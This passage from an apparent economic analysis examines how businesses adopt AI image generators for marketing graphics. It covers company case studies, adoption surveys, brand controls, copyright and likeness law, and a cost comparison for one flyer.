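Most of these experiments also measured an advertiser's gains while most competitors still used human-made pictures. After Taboola launched its tool, only about 3% of the pictures on the platform came from it. By October 2026, Resemble AI's software was flagging about one in 11 advertising files.

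Suppose ten bakeries compete for 100 clicks and get ten each. If one switches to AI pictures that are 19% more attractive, it gets almost 12 clicks and the others lose about two between them. Once all ten have switched, each is back to ten clicks but still saves the designer's fee. A bakery would have a reason to hire a designer again only if looking different brought in more money than the designer charged, and none of these experiments measured that.

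## How firms adopt the tools and what holds them back

Small businesses use image models to make their own graphics, and marketing departments use them to do production work that used to take weeks or go to outsiders. Agencies keep their clients but spend fewer hours on each job, and advertising platforms make ads for advertisers. Each change takes a different amount of paid work from designers. Some firms have restricted AI or stopped using it.

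### Small businesses that make their own graphics

Cimpress owns VistaPrint, an online printer for small businesses. In July 2026, it told investors about a new partnership with Canva (Cimpress, 2026). Customers can type a prompt into Canva and order a printed VistaPrint product without leaving the program. The service began in the US and Canada, and Cimpress expected to offer it in more than 25 other countries by the end of September. Business owners who order this way no longer need anyone to prepare a file for the printer, a step that image generators still leave to people.

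Cimpress makes its money from printing, so it gains if owners order more flyers, whoever designs them. According to MarketBeat, Meredith Burns, its head of investor relations, said AI could disrupt the design part of the business because many customers aren't professional designers, but that easier design tools should help the company overall. Sales have not jumped so far. Excluding acquisitions and currency movements, revenue grew 4% in the year to June 2026 and 3% in the last quarter, which included the first two months of Images 2.0. Cimpress also sells many other products, and most AI flyers probably never reach a printer, so its revenue is a poor guide to how many flyers owners make.

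Surveys suggest that making graphics and text is among small firms' main uses of AI. In a survey of 1,842 UK small-business owners by the insurer Simply Business, 63% of those who used AI used it to create content, more than for any other purpose, CMOtech UK reports. In the US, the accounting software company Intuit found that 78% of small and midsize businesses used AI and that 46% of those, or about 36% of all the businesses, used it for marketing, according to Janosi's *78% of SMBs Now Use AI Regularly as Branding Workflows Rapidly Evolve*.

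Janosi's article, which promotes the AI logo service Design.com, contrasts AI logo tools with branding packages that cost from $20,000 to more than $100,000. A bakery would never have bought such a package, so its price is a poor measure of what designers lose when the bakery generates a logo.

### Marketing departments that take production in-house

The Berlin-based online fashion retailer Zalando (2026) says AI now generates 90% of the marketing content on its site and app, up from almost none a year earlier. The figure covers banners, trend features and campaign pictures, but not product pages or advertising elsewhere. A production cycle that used to take six to eight weeks now takes a few days. Zalando could previously afford to adapt only some campaigns to its 27 markets, but it can now show the same product differently in Milan and Berlin.

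Zalando also says AI lets it publish 70% more content, according to RTÉ's *Zalando expects higher 2026 profit as AI drives productivity*, and FashionUnited's *Zalando fully embraces AI* reports that it did so without higher costs. If the 70% increase and the 90% AI-made share describe the same content, a department that used to publish 100 pieces, all made without AI, now publishes 170, of which 153 are AI-made and 17 are not. Of the 153 AI-made pieces, 83 replace conventional ones and 70 are extra.

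That rate of replacement seems much higher than is likely for small businesses' flyers, because Zalando already paid for professional pictures. But the calculation counts a small banner the same as a large photo shoot, and Zalando hasn't said how much of the old work went to outside photographers and designers. Creative workers may also have lost income even though total spending stayed constant, since Zalando now makes 70% more content at an average cost about 41% lower per piece, and some of the money may now go to software.

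Zalando's creative staff still choose the look of each picture and add details such as natural light and texture. The company also keeps human crews for major campaigns, including one with the actor Lily Collins, and these campaigns set the direction for each season. It reports that customers engage 10% more with the new content, but that content is also more local and more up to date, so the gain may have little to do with whether people or AI made the pictures.

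The payments company Klarna made a similar move earlier. In 2024 it said that using AI for tasks such as making images and running marketing campaigns saved about $10 million a year, according to iTnews' *Fintech Klarna using GenAI to cut marketing costs*. Wayt reports in *Klarna's AI Savings* that the company's sales and marketing expenses fell by 16%, to $161 million, over the first nine months of that year. At $10 million a year, AI would have saved $7.5 million in those nine months, about a quarter of the roughly $31 million fall. Even that share may be too high, because Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public and had been promoting itself as an AI company, which gave it a reason to make the savings sound large.

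### Agencies that keep the client

An agency can also keep the client and do the work faster. Jack Oddy, managing director of the British agency Soap Media, says it can now make three good variations of a promotional graphic in the time it used to budget for one. He says they are good only because a person first set a clear concept and standards. Godreau (2026) quotes him in *Will AI Replace Graphic Designers?*, published on Clutch, a marketplace where businesses find agencies.

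Suppose the agency used to budget nine hours for a graphic that now takes three. If the client takes three variations for the same fee, its designers still work nine hours. If the client wants only one, they work three, and the agency must either lower its price or keep the same fee and risk the client asking how long the job took. Oddy doesn't say which is more common, or whether Soap Media now employs fewer people or sends less work to freelancers.

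The larger threat to an agency is a client like Zalando that does the work itself. Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, found that British companies using AI tend to spend less on goods and services from other firms than companies that don't. One explanation it offers is that AI lets them buy less from outside, perhaps including advertising. But companies that already spent little on outside suppliers could also be more likely to adopt AI, and the figures cover all purchases, not just advertising.

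### Platforms that make the advertisement

Companies that sell advertising space now also offer to make the advertisements. On Facebook and Instagram, an advertiser can upload one product picture and let Meta, which owns both platforms, generate new backgrounds, sizes and wording. Meta then shows several versions and gives more views to those that people respond to. In October 2024, Meta told investors that more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million advertisements in the previous month. Three months later, it put the number of advertisers at more than four million.

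The 2024 figures come to about 15 advertisements per advertiser in a month. Few small firms would have paid a designer for 15 versions, so most of these advertisements probably would not have been made without the tools, though a designer might have made the first one. If one in every 15 replaced a paid design, Meta's tools would have displaced a million commissions that month, and if one in 150 did, the total would be a hundred thousand.

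Meta earns money when firms buy more advertising, and Cimpress when they print more, so both can give design away. A freelancer who sells only design can't match that price. Firms that use the free tools give up some control, however. A generated background may not match their other material, and they may not be able to edit an advertisement made inside one platform and reuse it on a poster.

### A company that banned AI from its design work

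Games Workshop, the British company behind the tabletop game Warhammer, doesn't use AI to design products or create its characters and imaginary worlds. Its *Annual report 2026* (2026) says this protects the "integrity and ownership" of its intellectual property. The company set out the policy in its half-year report in January. According to The Independent, the policy also bars AI from the company's competitions, and the report committed the company to respecting "our human creators".

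The company's accounts help explain the choice. In the year to May 2026 it spent £21.9 million, about 3% of its £659.7 million revenue, on a studio of about 460 people who make its miniatures, artwork, games and books. Halving the studio's cost would save about £11 million, or 4% of pre-tax profit. The company earned £32.9 million from licensing alone, mostly from video games. Its main business also depends on nobody else being able to sell its characters, so even a small risk to its ownership of them could cost more than AI would save.

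Games Workshop has to work to enforce its ban on AI. When its marketing depicted some products wrongly, the company checked whether anyone had used AI and found that the errors were human. It also says that other companies' software now seems to include AI automatically, which makes it hard to claim that nobody outside the studio uses AI.

In *Adopt an internal AI policy like Games Workshop, businesses urged*, lawyers at Pinsent Masons advise manufacturers and content creators to follow Games Workshop's example and adopt an internal AI policy. A policy can allow AI for some purposes and ban it for others, as some of the art directors interviewed by Adobe described. Small businesses also change their minds about AI without any policy. The owner of a Milwaukee bowling alley, for example, went back to making promotions himself.

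### How many firms use AI

Official surveys find much lower AI use than Intuit did, and much higher use in large firms than in small ones.

| Area and date | Smallest firms in the survey | Firms with 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2026 | 28% (0 to 9 staff) | 49% |
| US, December 2025 to May 2026 | under 20% (up to 4 staff) | 37% |
| EU, 2025 | 17% (10 to 49 staff) | 55% |

The British figures come from the ONS, the UK's statistics office, the American ones from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the European ones from Eurostat via Namirial's *Artificial Intelligence*. The rows aren't directly comparable because the surveys use different questions and size groups. The American survey, for example, covers use in the past two weeks and leaves out businesses with no employees, a group that would include many freelancers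 and market traders. In the US, AI use rose during those months among firms with at least 20 staff but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

Making pictures is one of the more common uses of AI. In June 2026, 16% of British firms with at least ten staff used AI to create visual content, just behind the 18% that used language models. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) puts the EU share generating pictures, video or audio at 9.5%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a longer version of the American survey and found that 18% of firms used AI. Of those, 52% used it in sales and marketing, or about 9% of all firms. Only about one firm in ten responded, so the results could be off if AI users were more or less willing to answer than other firms.

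Official figures may miss small businesses that use AI to make flyers. An owner who asks ChatGPT for a poster twice a year will usually answer no to a survey question about AI use in the past two weeks. In Britain, 55% of workers told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms with at least ten staff reported using it. The gap is partly due to employees using AI tools on their own initiative.

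### Whether firms buy less design

The most direct survey evidence on adoption comes from Clutch, which surveyed 403 American professionals through SurveyMonkey on 11 February 2026. In *The State of the Graphic Design Industry in 2026*, Godreau (2026) reports that 88% of businesses use AI design tools, 61% regularly or occasionally and 27% hardly at all.

| Effect of AI on the firm's need for design | Share |
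|---|---|
| Replaced only simple design tasks | 32% |
| Increased the amount of design it needs | 25% |
| Reduced its need for designers | 18% |
| No change | 17% |
| Too early to tell | 8% |

Clutch emphasises the 18% and tells readers that AI is not replacing designers. It lists agencies for readers to compare, and would lose business if firms stopped hiring them. Another 32% said the tools had replaced simple tasks, which is also a loss of work, since a designer who used to be paid for banners may have had little else to sell. Together, half the businesses reported that AI had replaced some design work.

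On the other hand, 47% said their design budgets had grown over the past year and only 12% said they had shrunk. Budgets can grow even as tools replace some tasks if firms spend the savings on other design. A design budget may also include software, so it isn't the same as designers' income. The survey predates Images 2.0 and balanced its sample by respondents' characteristics, not by firm size or type. If the 403 respondents were a random sample, the true share with less need for designers would be between about 14% and 22%.

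Official surveys, by contrast, find few job losses. Among British medium-sized firms, just under 7% say AI has reduced their headcount, and the share is lower among small firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI-related employment cuts at 2% of American firms. These results don't contradict the 18%, because headcount doesn't fall when a firm stops hiring a freelancer for its flyers. Freelancers probably suffer most of this displacement.

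The ONS also asked which jobs AI had affected, and more than half of the firms using it for visual content named creative or design roles. That is roughly one in 12 firms with at least ten staff. "Affected" could mean anything from faster work to redundancy.

### How firms keep the work consistent

A firm can keep its graphics consistent by limiting what an image model can change. Suppose a bank wants posters for 200 branches. A designer builds a brand template, an editable design that sets the colours and typeface and the positions of the logo and legal notice. Design programs such as Canva and Adobe Express let a firm lock those parts, so branch staff can change only the picture, the date and the address. The image model makes only the picture, so it never redraws the logo.

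The locks also make checking faster. If each poster has seven elements that take a minute each to check, checking 200 unlocked posters takes about 23 hours. With four of the seven elements locked, it takes ten hours.

The bank can reduce the work further with an approved image library. Staff generate a few dozen pictures, a designer rejects those that look wrong for the brand, and a lawyer clears the rest. Branches then choose from the library instead of generating their own pictures. If 50 branches each make a poster from a picture that took half an hour to review, the review adds only 36 seconds per poster.

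The last control is human sign-off by one named person, who compares the finished poster with the approved text and can reject it. Zalando uses a looser version for content that changes too quickly for fixed templates. Its system detects a trend and can draft a prompt, but creative staff revise the generic first image until it reaches what the company calls brand quality.

These controls existed before image models, because people also break brand rules. In Clutch's survey, 19% of businesses said their biggest problem with human designers was work that didn't fit their brand, the most common answer. Designers have to build the templates and libraries, but this often adds less work than the controls remove. If a designer used to spend an hour adapting each of the 200 posters and now spends 30 hours on one template, the bank buys 170 fewer hours of design. The bank could have made most of that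 saving with templates alone, before AI, and image models add a saving on the pictures.

### Who owns an AI-made picture

Games Workshop's concern about ownership has a basis in US copyright law, which protects only what a person creates. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts, even detailed ones, doesn't by itself make somebody the author of the resulting picture, because the user doesn't control how the model carries out the instructions. A person can still hold copyright in their own drawing where it remains visible in the output, in creative changes they make to a generated picture, or in an original selection and arrangement of pictures and text.

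The US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a collage-like image whose maker had repeatedly selected parts of an AI picture and had the model redraw them. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the parts but not the generated parts themselves. In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that nobody can register copyright in a work whose only listed author is a machine, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

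The lack of copyright in a generated image hardly matters to a bakery advertising its opening. A competitor could copy the picture of a croissant, but the flyer is useless to anyone after the opening, and the bakery can protect its name and logo as trade marks however it made them. Copyright matters much more to a company that sells or licenses pictures, because a video game studio has little reason to pay for a character that anybody may copy. Illustrators who use AI have the same problem, because they can't grant a client exclusive rights in a picture that nobody owns. Clients who need ownership therefore ask illustrators and agencies to disclose AI use, and may require a human to draw the final version.

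Ownership also depends partly on how much a person does after the model has finished. A designer who redraws the main figure and sets the type over a generated background can claim those contributions, so firms that may want to register a design have a reason to keep the sketches, prompts and successive versions. A business owner who accepts ChatGPT's first flyer has little to claim beyond any text they wrote, and copyright doesn't cover short phrases such as "Free coffee on Saturday".

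### Other people's pictures and faces

Firms also risk infringing someone else's copyright when they use generated pictures. Image models can reproduce well-known characters and come close to individual pictures in their training data. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the maker of one such model, over images of their characters. A business that prints such a picture on a flyer could be liable too. Under US law, it can infringe copyright without meaning to, although it may pay less if it did so innocently. If the copyright owner registered in time, a court can normally award $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was deliberate.

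The average legal cost per graphic may be small. If one generated picture in 10,000 led to a $20,000 claim, the average would be $2 per picture. A bakery can ignore that, but a bank may also have to withdraw a national campaign and explain itself to the press. Adobe and OpenAI promise to cover legal claims against some business customers over their models' output. These promises usually have conditions and may not cover free or personal plans.

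Generated faces carry a separate legal risk. Many American states give people some control over the commercial use of their likeness, and New York requires written consent before a business uses a living person's picture in advertising. A firm may receive a complaint if a generated face resembles a real person, or if an employee typed in a celebrity's name. The simplest precaution is to photograph a member of staff who agrees to it, or to leave people out.

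These legal risks don't seem to stop most firms. In the ONS survey, 41% of British firms with at least ten staff said that nothing had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Lack of expertise was among the most common obstacles, affecting about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 staff, and cost affected 7% to 14%, depending on size. Regulatory issues came up less often. The question covers all kinds of AI, so the results could understate how much copyright matters to a publisher or a toy maker.

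### The cost of one graphic

Generating a picture costs a few cents, but somebody also has to write the text, choose between pictures, correct the layout and check the result. The table compares three ways for a small company to get one flyer in print and social media versions. It assumes that an hour of an employee's time costs $35, including overheads, and that the company spreads a $20 monthly subscription over four graphics. As in the bakery example, the freelancer charges $25 an hour and works eight hours without AI or five with it.

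| Cost | Made in-house with AI | Freelancer using AI | Freelancer without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $5.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Freelancer's fee | $0 | $125.00 | $200.00 |
| Staff: briefing the freelancer and commenting on drafts | $0 | $52.50 (1½ h) | $52.50 (1½ h) |
| Staff: writing the text | $35.00 (1 h) | $0 | $0 |
| Staff: prompting and choosing | $35.00 (1 h) | $0 | $0 |
| Staff: correcting layout and brand details | $17.50 (½ h) | $0 | $0 |
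| Staff: preparing files | $17.50 (½ h) | $0 | $0 |
| Staff: checking the picture for copied elements and real faces | $8.75 (¼ h) | $8.75 (¼ h) | $0 |
| Staff: proofreading | $8.75 (¼ h) | $8.75 (¼ h) | $8.75 (¼ h) |
| Total | $127.50 | $195.00 | $261.25 |

The in-house flyer costs about a third less than one from a freelancer who uses AI, and about half as much as one from a freelancer who doesn't. Nearly all of its cost is staff time, so the total would fall if image models needed less correction but would hardly change if they were only cheaper or faster. An owner who spends half an hour with ChatGPT and posts the first acceptable result skips most of this work and pays almost nothing.

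The cheaper option also depends on the value of the staff time used. Making a flyer in-house takes 3½ hours of staff time, while hiring the AI-using freelancer takes two. Both options cost $285 when staff time is worth $80 an hour, and above that rate the freelancer is cheaper. A law firm would therefore spend less by hiring the freelancer than by having a partner make the flyer, even with an excellent model. For ordinary staff, the in-house flyer is $67.50 cheaper. If a misprint costs $300, the in-house flyer would have to be at least 22.5 percentage points more likely to contain one to lose that advantage.

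Legal review can make AI-made flyers more expensive than hand-drawn ones for a large company. Suppose a bank's lawyer spends an hour, at $150, clearing every AI-made picture. An in-house flyer then costs $277.50 and one from a freelancer using AI costs $345, while one from a freelancer who draws by hand still costs $261.25. But if the bank uses the cleared picture in 20 flyers, the review adds only $7.50 to each, and the in-house version costs $135. Review costs therefore protect designers' one-off commissions better than they protect work that a company repeats many times.
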